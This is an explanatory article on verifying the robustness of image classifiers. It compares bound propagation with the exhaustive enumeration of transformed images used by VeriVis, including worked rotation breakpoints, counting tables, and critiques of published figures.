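# Verifying image classifiers: bound propagation compared with enumerating every transformed image

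## What is proved when an image classifier is verified?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or the digit 7. Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions with thousands to hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers that training fits to labelled examples. A network can label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. Ordinary changes, such as a tilted camera or dimmer light, also cause errors.

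Verification means trying to prove that such failures cannot happen. A verifier takes a network, one image with its correct label, and a description of the allowed changes, and tries to prove that the network still gives the correct label after any of those changes. One approach generates every distinct image that the change can produce and runs the classifier on each. Another calculates bounds that hold for a continuous set of images at once. Both try to prove the same mathematical statement, which is much narrower than the word "verified" suggests.

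### From pixels to a margin

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a grey image, each pixel is one integer from 0 (black) to 255 (white); in a colour image, it is three such integers, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, contains colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, so each photograph is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 integers. Papers usually divide these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1, and a change of 1/255 is then one grey level.

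The classifier is a function f from an image's list of pixel values to one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. f is a chain of layers, each made of many units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers v₁, …, vₙ from the preceding layer, forms the weighted sum z = b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, and usually outputs max(0, z). This function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, each neuron receives only a small patch of the preceding layer, and neurons across the image share one set of weights. Verification is hard because the network has thousands of ReLUs, each with a kink at zero. Without them, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum per class, and finding its worst case over a range of pixel values would take a few lines of arithmetic.

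What matters for a proof is the distance between the right class and its nearest rival. For an image x with correct label y, the margin is

margin(x) = f_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of f_i(x),

the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and −0.3 for "truck". Its margin is 1.5. If darkening the picture moves the first two scores to 3.0 and 3.2, the margin is −0.2 and the label is now "dog".

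Write S(x) for the perturbation set, the set of all changed versions of x that the user wants covered. Local robustness is then the statement

for all x′ in S(x), margin(x′) > 0.

A single x′ in S(x) that breaks the inequality is a counterexample. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) treats the statement as a minimisation problem, where the goal is to find the smallest margin over S(x). If that margin is positive, the property holds and every image in S(x) has at least that margin, but if it is negative, the image where it occurs is a counterexample.

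A person chooses the label y and judges that it remains correct for every image in S(x). No verifier checks that judgement. For example, raising the brightness of a cat photograph by 255 levels produces a white rectangle, for which "cat" is no longer the right label. Some definitions omit y and require only that the network's answer stay the same across S(x). Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a proof shows that a prediction is stable, but not whether it is correct. A network that is confidently wrong about x may provably give the same wrong answer throughout S(x).

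### Noise in every pixel, or one dial

Everything now depends on the choice of S(x), and two kinds dominate the literature.

The pixel-noise ball contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. Mathematicians call it an L-infinity ball, though it is shaped like a cube because each value can change independently of the others. It has one dimension per value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The radius ε is typically small. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, test CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 and 8/255, which are two and eight grey levels.

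A transformation family changes all the pixels together according to one or a few numbers, called the transformation parameters. For brightness, the parameter is a shift c, and each pixel value v becomes v + c, cut off at 0 and 255. Shifting the picture sideways and vertically takes two parameters. As one parameter varies, the image traces a curve through the 3,072-dimensional space of possible images, or a surface if there are two parameters. *Manitest* (2015), a method for measuring how well classifiers tolerate geometric changes, treats the transformed versions of one image as a manifold, the general term for such curves and surfaces.

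Pixel values are integers, so one can count the images in each set. With noise of one grey level, each of the 3,072 values can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, which gives 3 options per value. A brightness shift of up to 100 levels in either direction has 201 settings, including no shift.

| Change to a 32×32 colour image | Free numbers | Distinct images, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 1 grey level | 3,072 | 3^3072, about 10^1466 |
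| Noise of 8 grey levels | 3,072 | 17^3072, about 10^3780 |
| Brightness shift of up to 100 levels | 1 | 201 |
| Shift of up to 3 whole pixels each way, in both directions | 2 | 49 |
| That shift, followed by the brightness change | 3 | 9,849 |

These counts are upper limits because values cannot go below 0 or above 255. A computer classifying a billion images a second since the beginning of the universe would have finished fewer than 10^27 of them. The gap grows with image size. The competition report *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes a benchmark on VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. For an image of that size, one level of noise gives about 10^71820 versions, while the brightness shift still gives 201.

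A brightness shift of 100 levels takes an image far from the original along a single line, while a ball of radius two levels covers every direction but only a short distance. The transformation family is therefore not simply a smaller, easier version of the ball. A proof for a ball of radius 100 levels would also cover the brightness shift, but robustness over a ball that wide is close to impossible. At a radius of 128 levels, every image's ball contains the same flat grey picture, so no classifier could be robust on two images with different labels.

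### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The usual way to check a program is to test it on examples, which here means drawing changed images from S(x) and looking for a wrong label. One wrong label proves the property false, but right labels prove it true only if the tests cover every image in S(x). Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Random sampling is a particularly weak test for pixel noise, because at small radii it rarely finds an adversarial example, even where one is easy to compute.

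An attack is a more directed search for counterexamples. The best-known method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how a small change in each pixel value affects the network's error, moves all the values in the direction that increases the error, brings the result back into the ball if it has moved outside, and repeats. Users typically restart it from many random points. PGD finds counterexamples quickly in many networks. But because it follows the local slope, it can end at a local minimum where the margin is still positive, even though the margin is lower elsewhere.

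Even a strong attack can fail to find counterexamples that exist, so its failure does not prove that a network has none. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks on synthetic data, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. They planted ten counterexamples in each by training the network to give a wrong answer at chosen points and right answers around them. They then attacked the networks with PGD, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where the team measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from the boundary where the label becomes correct again, on inputs ranging from −1 to 1. Because these networks are artificial, the result does not show how often attacks miss counterexamples in ordinarily trained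 networks.

### Sound, complete and unknown

A verifier can return one of three verdicts on an instance (one network, one image and one perturbation set): the property holds, the property fails, with a counterexample, or the result is unknown. A timeout counts as unknown.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Definitions of completeness vary a little. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a complete algorithm as one that predicts every true property to be true. By this definition, a program that always answers "robust" is complete but useless. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but equally useless, so the two terms are informative only when used together.

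Two entrants in the 2026 competition differ in what their verdicts guarantee. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, runs a PGD attack, then calculates bounds, and gives up if neither settles the question, so it is sound but incomplete. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and an optimiser's search, and its developer describes the resulting "holds" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers penalised unsoundness more than incompleteness. Ladner and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong verdict. Since nobody generally knows the true answer beforehand, they required any tool that reported a violation to supply a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but checking a proof takes longer.

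A verifier can also have bugs that make it unsound, even if its method is sound on paper. When Zhou and colleagues ran leading verifiers on their planted counterexamples, two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, returned "proved" for several instances that were false by construction. The errors came from a shared library that, without warning, treated the windows of every average-pooling layer (which replaces each patch of values with its mean) as non-overlapping. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

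Complete verification can also be slow. For ReLU networks, finding the exact minimum margin over a pixel-noise ball is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Kaulen and colleagues note that hard instances often can't be solved with any reasonable amount of computing. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit therefore sometimes returns "unknown".

### One image at a time

Researchers summarise results over many images as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust over the stated perturbation set. An "unknown" result counts against the network, so certified accuracy can understate the true share but not overstate it. The share of correctly classified images that withstand an attack can only overstate it, because the attack fails on every robust image and may also fail on others. The true share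 for a given test set therefore lies between the two figures. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and provable robustness are logically independent, and a network may resist every known attack while the verifier can certify almost none of its classifications.

Certified accuracy can also be far below ordinary accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks that differed only in random seed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. All ten classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly. At ε = 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the networks.

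A proof of local robustness covers only one image and its perturbation set, so any expectation that a high score on one set of images will carry over to others is statistical and gets no support from the proofs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that robustness in any collection of such neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in an unchecked one. Le and Cao tested whether scores carry over by splitting their 100 images into halves and comparing the networks' scores on each. On MNIST, the correlations between the two halves were about 0.96 or more. On photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks sorted by whether they showed frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, but with only ten networks and fifty images per half, chance could have affected that figure considerably.

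*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) introduces global robustness as local robustness at every possible input. Taken literally, no useful classifier can satisfy this requirement. If an image that the network labels "cat" is turned into one that it labels "truck" by changing one pixel value by one level at a time, the label flips at some step, and the image just before the flip is not robust even to noise of one grey level. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore restrict the requirement to images whose margin is at least some threshold δ, and search for the smallest δ at which it holds. For one MNIST network, and a change that blackens a 3×3 square in the middle of the image, their tool found, within a three-hour limit, the exact threshold above which no image that the network classifies as a 2 can turn into a 3. The guarantee covers all possible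 grids of pixels, including meaningless static, because nobody has a formal description of which grids are real pictures. For most image classifiers, verification can provide only local proofs.

### Two routes to a local proof

Enumeration runs the classifier on every image in S(x) and checks the margins. If S(x) contains 201 images, it checks all 201. The result is either a proof or a counterexample, never "unknown", and the method needs no access to the network's weights. VeriVis, the system that Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) present in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, works even on commercial image-recognition services that reveal only their outputs. Enumeration does need a list that provably includes every image, which is harder to produce for rotation by any angle than for brightness changes in whole grey levels. It is infeasible for pixel noise on a full image.

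Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, limits on each neuron's value that hold for every input in a set, without checking the images one by one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes it as the dominant practical approach. The set is usually the solid ball, which includes fractional pixel values, so a proof covers infinitely many inputs, including all 10^1466 integer images. The method needs the network's weights, and its limits are generally looser than the true limits. If the lower limit on the margin is above zero, the property holds. Otherwise, the network may still be robust, and the verifier must either return "unknown" or split the set into smaller pieces and calculate again.

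## How does checking every transformed image work?

Even a narrow range of camera angles contains infinitely many settings, but these produce only finitely many images. This is because a digital image has whole-number pixel positions and values, and a tiny change of angle often changes none of them. Pei and colleagues used this fact to build VeriVis. Given an image and a transformation, the system works out a finite list of settings that together produce every possible result, generates those images, and runs the classifier on each. This resembles explicit-state model checking, an older method of verifying ordinary software by visiting every state a program can reach.

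### Where each pixel gets its value

To rotate a picture, software typically takes each pixel of the new image and calculates where in the original its colour comes from. That position usually falls between pixels, say at column 40.3 and row 17.8. The simplest programs copy the value of the nearest pixel, here column 40 and row 18. (Programs that blend several neighbouring pixels need a different, longer list of images to check.) As the angle grows, the position moves along a circular arc, but the copied value can change only when a different pixel becomes the nearest.

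To find these crossings, Pei and colleagues split each transformation T into two functions. The first, "dependent pixels" (DP), gives the positions in the original image I that determine the pixel at position (i, j) of the new image when the parameter is c. The second, the "dependence function" (DF), turns the values at those positions into the new value. The new pixel is then

T(I; c) at (i, j) = DF( I(DP(I, (i, j); c)); c ).

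DP returns the position (i, j) itself for brightness and contrast, and DF adds c to the value for brightness or multiplies it by c for contrast. For rotation, scaling, translation, reflection and shear (which slants the image), DP returns another position and DF copies the value there. For blurring, DP returns a square window of width c around the pixel, and DF takes the average or median of the values inside. Erosion and dilation use the window's minimum and maximum instead. Occlusion pastes a fixed patch over part of the image, and its parameter is the position of the patch's corner.

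The split helps because each pixel in the transformed image depends on only a few pixels in the original. If each transformed pixel could depend on all of them and take any value, a 28×28 greyscale image would have up to 256^784 transformed versions.

### Critical parameter values

Pei and colleagues define critical parameter values as a finite increasing sequence c₁ < c₂ < … < c_m within the allowed range such that, for every c between two neighbours cᵢ and cᵢ₊₁,

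T(I; c) = T(I; cᵢ) or T(I; c) = T(I; cᵢ₊₁).

Any setting between two entries therefore produces an image that one of those entries already produces. If the list also reaches both ends of the range, a classifier that gives the correct label on the listed images gives it on all of them. For translation with rounding, the list consists of the whole-pixel shifts. For rotation, the entries lie at uneven distances, and VeriVis has to calculate them pixel by pixel:

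1. Start with an empty list and take one pixel position (i, j).
2. Find every set of source positions that DP can return for it. For each set, solve backwards for a value of c that produces it, and add that value to the list if it lies within the range.
3. For each of those sets, find every value that DF can return, solve backwards for c again, and add the results that lie within the range.
4. Repeat for all other positions, then merge and sort the list.

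These steps don't involve the classifier, so the same transformed versions of a picture can be used to test any network that accepts images of that size.

### A quarter turn of nine pixels

The smallest interesting case is a 3×3 image rotated counterclockwise about its centre by an angle θ between 0° and 90°. Letters stand for the pixel values, with rows abc, def and ghi from top to bottom. With the origin at the centre and the vertical axis pointing up, every pixel coordinate is −1, 0 or 1 before the rotation, and the middle pixel, e, stays in place throughout.

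The right-hand edge pixel is at (1, 0). To find its new colour, the program turns that point back by θ, which gives (cos θ, −sin θ). Below 30°, the nearest pixel is still (1, 0). At 30°, the second coordinate reaches −½ and the nearest pixel becomes the corner (1, −1). At 60°, the first coordinate falls to ½ and the nearest pixel becomes (0, −1). By symmetry, the other three edge pixels change source at the same two angles.

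The corner pixel at (1, 1) lies √2 from the centre, so its colour comes from the point (√2 cos(45° − θ), √2 sin(45° − θ)). The first coordinate stays between 1 and √2 and always rounds to 1. The second drops below ½ when sin(45° − θ) = 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354, at about 24.3°, and below −½ at about 65.7°. The other corners again follow by symmetry. Four breakpoints divide the quarter turn into five intervals, each with its own pixel map:

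| Angle | New image, rows from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| 0° to 24.3° | abc, def, ghi |
| 24.3° to 30° | bbf, def, dhh |
| 30° to 60° | bcf, aei, dgh |
| 60° to 65.7° | bff, beh, ddh |
| 65.7° to 90° | cfi, beh, adg |

Between 24.3° and 30°, the four corner colours disappear and each of the four edge colours appears twice. The angles 0°, 27°, 45°, 63° and 90° cover all five maps. If all nine letters stand for the same grey, the five maps produce only one image, so the number of critical values is an upper limit on the number of distinct images.

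For a larger image, the program needs the angle at which a pixel starting at (i, j) meets the border of a new cell at some point (i′, j′). It is

c = arccos( (ii′ + jj′) / (√(i² + j²) √(i′² + j′²)) ).

The ij + i′j′ in the numerator of the published formula is evidently a misprint. For the edge pixel at (1, 0) and the border point (√3/2, ½), the formula gives 64.3° instead of 30°.

The list can be incomplete if its values are chosen at random. In the general algorithm, Pei and colleagues assume that the backward step picks one value at random from all those that give the same result. For the 3×3 image, this might add 10°, 45° and 80° for an edge pixel and 12°, 40° and 70° for a corner pixel. These angles cover every source of each pixel, but none falls between 24.3° and 30°, where the corners have changed source and the edges have not. The method described for rotation avoids this gap by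 calculating the angles at which each pixel's source changes.

The image exactly at a crossing can differ from the images on either side of it. If the program rounds halves upward, then at exactly 30° the top and left edge pixels have already changed source while the right and bottom ones have not, which produces a sixth image. A safe list of angles therefore contains every breakpoint and one angle from each gap between breakpoints, which makes nine angles for the quarter turn.

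Mathematicians had studied the same breakpoints for their own sake. Nouvel and Rémila, in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, call them hinge angles and define them as the angles α for which integers p, q and k satisfy

2q cos α + 2p sin α = 2k + 1.

For the edge pixel, p = 1, q = 0 and k = 0 give sin α = ½, or 30°. Three integers represent each hinge angle, and a program can decide which of two angles is larger using integer arithmetic alone. It can therefore sort the breakpoints exactly, without calculating a sine or cosine that might be wrong in the last digit.

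### How long the list gets

Pei and colleagues derive an upper limit on how fast each list grows with the number of pixels, n. For example, O(n²) means that the list's length grows at most in proportion to n².

The number of brightness or contrast settings to check is O(1), meaning it does not grow with image size. Pixel values are integers, so all pixels round to a new level at the same brightness shift, and the 511 whole-number shifts from −255 to 255 cover every case. Contrast requires more checks because pixels with different values change at different factors. If the software drops fractions, a pixel of value 100 reaches 121 at a factor of 1.21, while a pixel of value 200 reaches 241 at 1.205. There are 256 possible starting values and 256 possible results, so 65,536 factors are enough for an image of any size.

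For an image with n pixels, translation and occlusion produce O(n) different images, because a shift or a patch has at most about n positions. Rotation produces O(n²), because each of the n pixels can take its colour from at most n places. Scaling has separate horizontal and vertical factors. If the image is w pixels wide and h pixels high, each of the w columns can move to w places and each of the h rows to h places, which allows w² × h² = n² pairs of factors. In a shear, the distance a pixel moves sideways also depends on its row, so the horizontal parameter can have w × h × w critical values. The vertical parameter can have w × h × h, and the product of the two is n³.

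The ranges that the team tested gave these maximum counts:

| Transformation | Range | Growth | 100×100 | 192×256 | 224×224 | 299×299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average blur | window of 2 to 10 pixels | O(n) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Median blur | the same, odd widths only | O(n) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Erosion | window of 2 to 5 pixels | O(n) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dilation | window of 2 to 5 pixels | O(n) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
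| Reflection | three directions | O(1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 levels | O(1) | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Translation | −10 to 10 pixels | O(n) | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Contrast | factor of 0.5 to 2 | O(1) | 32,512 | 32,512 | 32,512 | 32,512 |
| Occlusion | every position of the patch | O(n) | 6,400 | 40,592 | 33,856 | 67,081 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | O(n²) | 8,370 | 106,722 | 95,496 | 225,552 |
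| Scaling | factor of 0.99 to 1.01 | O(n²) | 10,000 | 230,580 | 244,036 | 788,544 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | O(n³) | 5,140 | 238,824 | 250,000 | 810,000 |

The same paper's introduction gives 95,496 as the number of rotations for 299×299 images, but geometry supports the 224×224 size in the table. Between −2° and 2°, the pixels of a 224×224 image make roughly 95,600 cell-border crossings, if each angle shared by four symmetric pixels is counted once.

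Two other entries in the table look slightly too low. The table lists 200 brightness settings, but the range contains 201. It also lists 400 shifts, but shifting an image by up to 10 pixels each way, horizontally and vertically, gives 441. Either the table is inexact or a loop stopped one step before the end of the range, in which case VeriVis left a few images unchecked.

For rotation, O(n²) is too pessimistic. A pixel's source moves along a single circle and can't visit every cell of the image, so the number of borders it crosses grows with its distance from the centre. Nouvel and Rémila prove that an image of radius m pixels has fewer than 8m³ hinge angles. Since the radius grows with the square root of n, the list grows at most in proportion to n^1.5. In the table, the number of rotations rises by a factor of 2.36 from 224×224 to 299×299. Growth in proportion to n^1.5 would give 2.38,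 and growth in proportion to n² would give 3.17.

The geometric ranges are narrow. In a 224×224 image, rotating by 2° moves the midpoint of an edge by about four pixels, and scaling by 1% moves it by about one. The number of critical angles is roughly proportional to the range, so checking rotations of up to 30° in either direction would require about 1.4 million images for each photograph.

### Results on fifteen systems

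Pei and colleagues used VeriVis to check six networks trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), five commercial image-recognition services, and four networks that steer a car from camera pictures. They call a classifier k-safe on an image if its top label for every transformed version is among its top k labels for the original. Their main tests use k = 1, so the top label must not change. The test doesn't use the true label, so a pass proves only that the prediction is stable. For the driving networks, the steering output had to stay within 0.1 of its original value.

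Every system violated every property the team tested on it, for at least some of the ten images used per property. MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, changed its label for an average of 23 of the 200 brightness shifts and for about 11,500 of up to 95,496 rotations. One brightness shift changed VGG-16's label from "pomegranate" to "starfish". A patch over part of the road changed one driving network's steering output from 4° right to 44° right.

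The averages are weak evidence about which network is better because they cover only ten images. For shear, VGG-19 averages 61,593 violations and MobileNet averages 10, but two or three images that fail at nearly all of the 250,000 shears would be enough to produce the VGG-19 figure.

A larger test covered MobileNet on 100,000 images, with the four transformations that need only three or four versions of each image. The label stayed the same in every version for 28.5% of images under median blur, 31.0% under dilation, 32.8% under reflection and 34.6% under erosion. The network's ordinary accuracy on these images was 70.7%. The paper's summary presents the mean of the four shares, 31.7%, as the average share of test images that VeriVis could verify, but this figure covers only one network and four of the properties that take the least computation to check.

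These shares include images on which the network is consistently wrong, so they are not certified accuracy, which can only be equal or lower. But they are exact, and for each of the remaining 65% to 71% of images, VeriVis found a transformed version whose label changed. Some of these failures may not matter much to a user, since reflection includes turning a photograph upside down.

The full list of violations also shows where they occur. For one image, MobileNet failed whenever the blur window was wider than about six pixels. Failures under brightness changes followed no obvious pattern, so a tester who tries only a few brightness levels could easily miss them.

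### One counterexample is enough

In the evaluation's best-known result, VeriVis finds up to 64.8 times more violations than projected gradient descent. Pei and colleagues compared the two methods on brightness changes, for MobileNet and one driving network, and counted the brightness levels at which each found a wrong output. VeriVis enumerates all 200 levels and records every failure, while gradient descent moves towards one failure and is not designed to list the others.

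One violating level is enough to refute the property, so listing 65 doesn't refute it any better. It would be more informative to know how many images had violations when the gradient search found none, which the ratio of 64.8 doesn't show. Gradient search is also an odd choice for brightness, since trying all 200 levels takes little compute.

To check combined transformations, VeriVis pairs every critical value of one with every critical value of the next, so average blur, brightness and translation together give 9 × 200 × 400 = 720,000 images. The team found more violations for combinations than the product of the separate counts, and concluded that combining transformations creates new kinds of failure. This conclusion also calls for caution, because a picture that fails from a brightness change alone will often still fail when it is shifted as well.

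MobileNet averages 23.2 violating brightness levels and 61 violating shifts, and the product of these is about 1,400. In about 20,000 pairs, however, at least one of the two changes already causes a failure on its own, so the number of violating pairs should be well above 1,400 even if the two changes never interact.

A complete list of failures is useful for training. Pei and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on violating images, then counted violations again on ten random test images for average blur, brightness and translation. When the training images came from different photographs than the test images, violations fell by 60.2% in the best case. This figure counts the transformation settings that cause violations, so an image that drops from 50 violations to 20 is still not robust.

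Using several networks at once may not help much either, because Pei and colleagues found that many images that fooled one ImageNet network also fooled others.

### Access to the outputs only

VeriVis needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any type of layer, and the number of layers affects only the time per image. For the slowest classifier and the slowest driving network, checking one photograph on a laptop took between 0.3 seconds and 31 minutes, depending on the transformation.

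The commercial services in the test came from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. Each query cost $0.001, so 200 brightness levels cost 20 cents per photograph, while 95,496 rotations would have cost about $95. Pei and colleagues therefore did not test these services on contrast, rotation, shear, scaling or translation. The top label changed at an average of 25 of the 200 brightness levels for Clarifai and about 100 for Microsoft.

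Some of this instability may come from wording. The services can give the same picture loosely related labels, such as "spider", "arachnid" and "invertebrate", and with k = 1 a switch between them counts as a violation. For MobileNet, violations fell sharply when the team raised k from 1 to 2. Other changes are clearly errors, such as a picture of a spider labelled "water" after erosion.

Because the method treats the classifier as a black box, a user can also add a transformation without changing the method. The team simulated fog by blurring a fog mask with windows of different widths and laying it over the picture. The window width is an integer, so the list of images to check is finite from the start. They found hundreds of violations in MobileNet, the Google service and one driving network.

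### What later researchers kept

Checking every case has worked best where the input is small. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) apply the idea, without citing VeriVis, to networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Jia and Rinard add a layer in front of the network that rounds each number to one of a fixed set of values, which gives a grid of 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs.

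Jia and Rinard ran their larger network on every possible rounded input in 0.87 seconds, which was enough to check any property of this kind. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, needed 171 seconds for a single property. VeriVis uses rounding that image software already does, whereas Jia and Rinard add a rounding layer to the system, and their proof holds only if that layer stays there in operation. Their proof covers every input the network can receive, which a list of transformed photographs cannot do.

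*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the approach from single decisions to whole encounters between aircraft. It rounds the state of the aircraft instead of the network's input and works backwards from unsafe states, which reduces the number of cases to check.

Researchers have used enumeration on images mainly for changes that are discrete by nature. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019), Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues check translation and occlusion by generating every transformed image. They report that this takes a reasonable time for the small images they study, but warn that the number of versions multiplies when several changes occur together.

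For brightness, contrast, colour and rotation, however, Mohapatra and colleagues argue that the settings "cannot be enumerated". A classifier tested at a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90° could be right at 30° and at 30.00009° but wrong somewhere in between. Checking the critical values covers those angles too, but only if the software rounds. Mohapatra's team treats pixel values as real numbers, so a brightness shift of 0.3 grey levels gives a different input from no shift at all. Both teams are right, because they are describing different perturbation sets.

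Most later work on rotation follows the continuous view. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) encloses each pixel's possible values between piecewise linear bounds. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) calculates linear bounds for each pixel over a whole interval of angles, aiming to verify networks that detect runways for landing aircraft. None of the tools it compares enumerates images.

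*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) describes a search method that also uses only the network's inputs and outputs, but doesn't check every transformed image. It queries the network at the centre of a region of settings, splits the most promising regions and queries again. Its guarantee of convergence depends on the network's output changing at a limited rate between the settings it has tried.

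## When does a finite list of images cover the whole transformation?

A list of critical angles covers every rotation only if the software copies each new pixel from a single old one. Copying leaves jagged edges, so much image software blends neighbouring pixels instead. A blended image changes with the smallest change of angle. Checking a finite number of blended images can still prove something about the angles in between, but only with a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change.

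### Copying one pixel or blending four

The most common way to blend, according to Cohen and colleagues, is bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four pixels around the source position. If that position lies a fraction a of the way from one column to the next and a fraction b of the way from one row to the next, the new value is

(1 − a)(1 − b)·p₀₀ + a(1 − b)·p₁₀ + (1 − a)b·p₀₁ + ab·p₁₁,

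where p₀₀ is the pixel at the starting column and row, p₁₀ is one column further on, p₀₁ is one row further on, and p₁₁ is both.

When the 3×3 image with rows abc, def and ghi is rotated by θ, the right-hand edge pixel takes its colour from the point (cos θ, −sin θ). Let f be 200 and let e, h and i all be 100. A program that copies the nearest pixel gives the edge pixel the value 200 until 30° and 100 after that. A program that blends neighbouring pixels gives it 100 + 100 cos θ (1 − sin θ), which drops to 198.2 by 1° and falls smoothly to 100 at 90°.

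If the program then rounds to whole grey levels, the number of different images is finite again. The edge pixel passes through 101 values during the quarter turn and changes at 100 angles, the first at about 0.29°. If f were 101, the pixel would change at only one angle. The breakpoints therefore depend on the picture as well as the geometry, so each photograph needs its own list. One list of nearest-pixel breakpoints, however, works for every picture of the same size.

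These lists are also much longer. As a 224×224 image rotates from −2° to 2°, the source positions move a total of about 300,000 pixel widths. If pixel values change by ten levels per pixel width (a rough guess for ordinary photographs), a grey image has about 3 million breakpoints and a colour image about 9 million, compared with 95,496 when the program copies pixel values. VeriVis took about 12 minutes to check the shorter list on VGG-19. At that speed, checking 9 million images would take about 19 hours per photograph.

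A program can also keep the fractions and pass them straight to the network, which usually works with fractional numbers. Computers store only finitely many of these, but the common 32-bit format has more than eight million between 0.5 and 1 alone, so no list of practical length covers all the images. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) studies this case and contrasts it with the "much more restricted (discrete) setting" of VeriVis. Brute-force enumeration works in that setting, but the set of transformed images in the 2019 paper is uncountable.

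The VeriVis paper doesn't make it entirely clear whether its experiments copied pixel values or interpolated between them. Pei and colleagues calculate the critical angles for a program that copies, but they produced the images with OpenCV, a standard image-processing library, and don't report their interpolation setting. OpenCV's rotation routine uses bilinear interpolation by default. If they kept that default, an image that passed at all 95,496 angles could still fail at an angle in between. The violations they found would still be real. Their shares of fully verified images would also remain valid, because those came from blurring, erosion, dilation and reflection, which need no interpolation.

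*Analysis of convolutional neural network image classifiers in a rotationally symmetric model* (2022) uses nearest-pixel rotation partly because it only copies values around the pixel grid, which simplifies the proofs.

Even a complete list covers only one application of the transformation. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that, with interpolation, two rotations in a row do not generally give the same result as one rotation by the combined angle. The 3×3 image shows that this also happens with copying. A turn of 27° produces the rows bbf, def and dhh, and a second turn of 27° changes nothing. A single turn of 54° produces bcf, aei and dgh instead. A program that rotates an image twice can therefore produce images missing from the list for a single rotation.

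### A grid of angles is an attack

When no complete list is available, one alternative is to test evenly spaced settings. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) did this in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* for rotations of up to 30° in either direction, combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Their grid has 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, for a total of 775 versions of each image. They used bilinear interpolation and filled the empty corners with black.

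The grid search found a wrong label for most images:

| Test collection | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under grid search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

The search that Engstrom and colleagues call exhaustive tests only the transformations on a grid. Neighbouring angles are 2° apart, and neighbouring shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. The 31% of ImageNet photographs that passed may include some that fail at 7° or with a shift of five pixels, so the figure is an upper limit on the share that is truly robust.

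The grid was a much stronger attack than gradient search, even though the gradient search ran for 200 steps. For pixel noise, gradient methods usually find inputs that are close to the worst. For rotations and shifts, the classifier's error rises and falls many times across the range of settings, so gradient search often gets stuck. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) shows an isolated failure, in which a standard network classifies a picture correctly at most of the rotations in a grid but labels it "airplane" at one of them.

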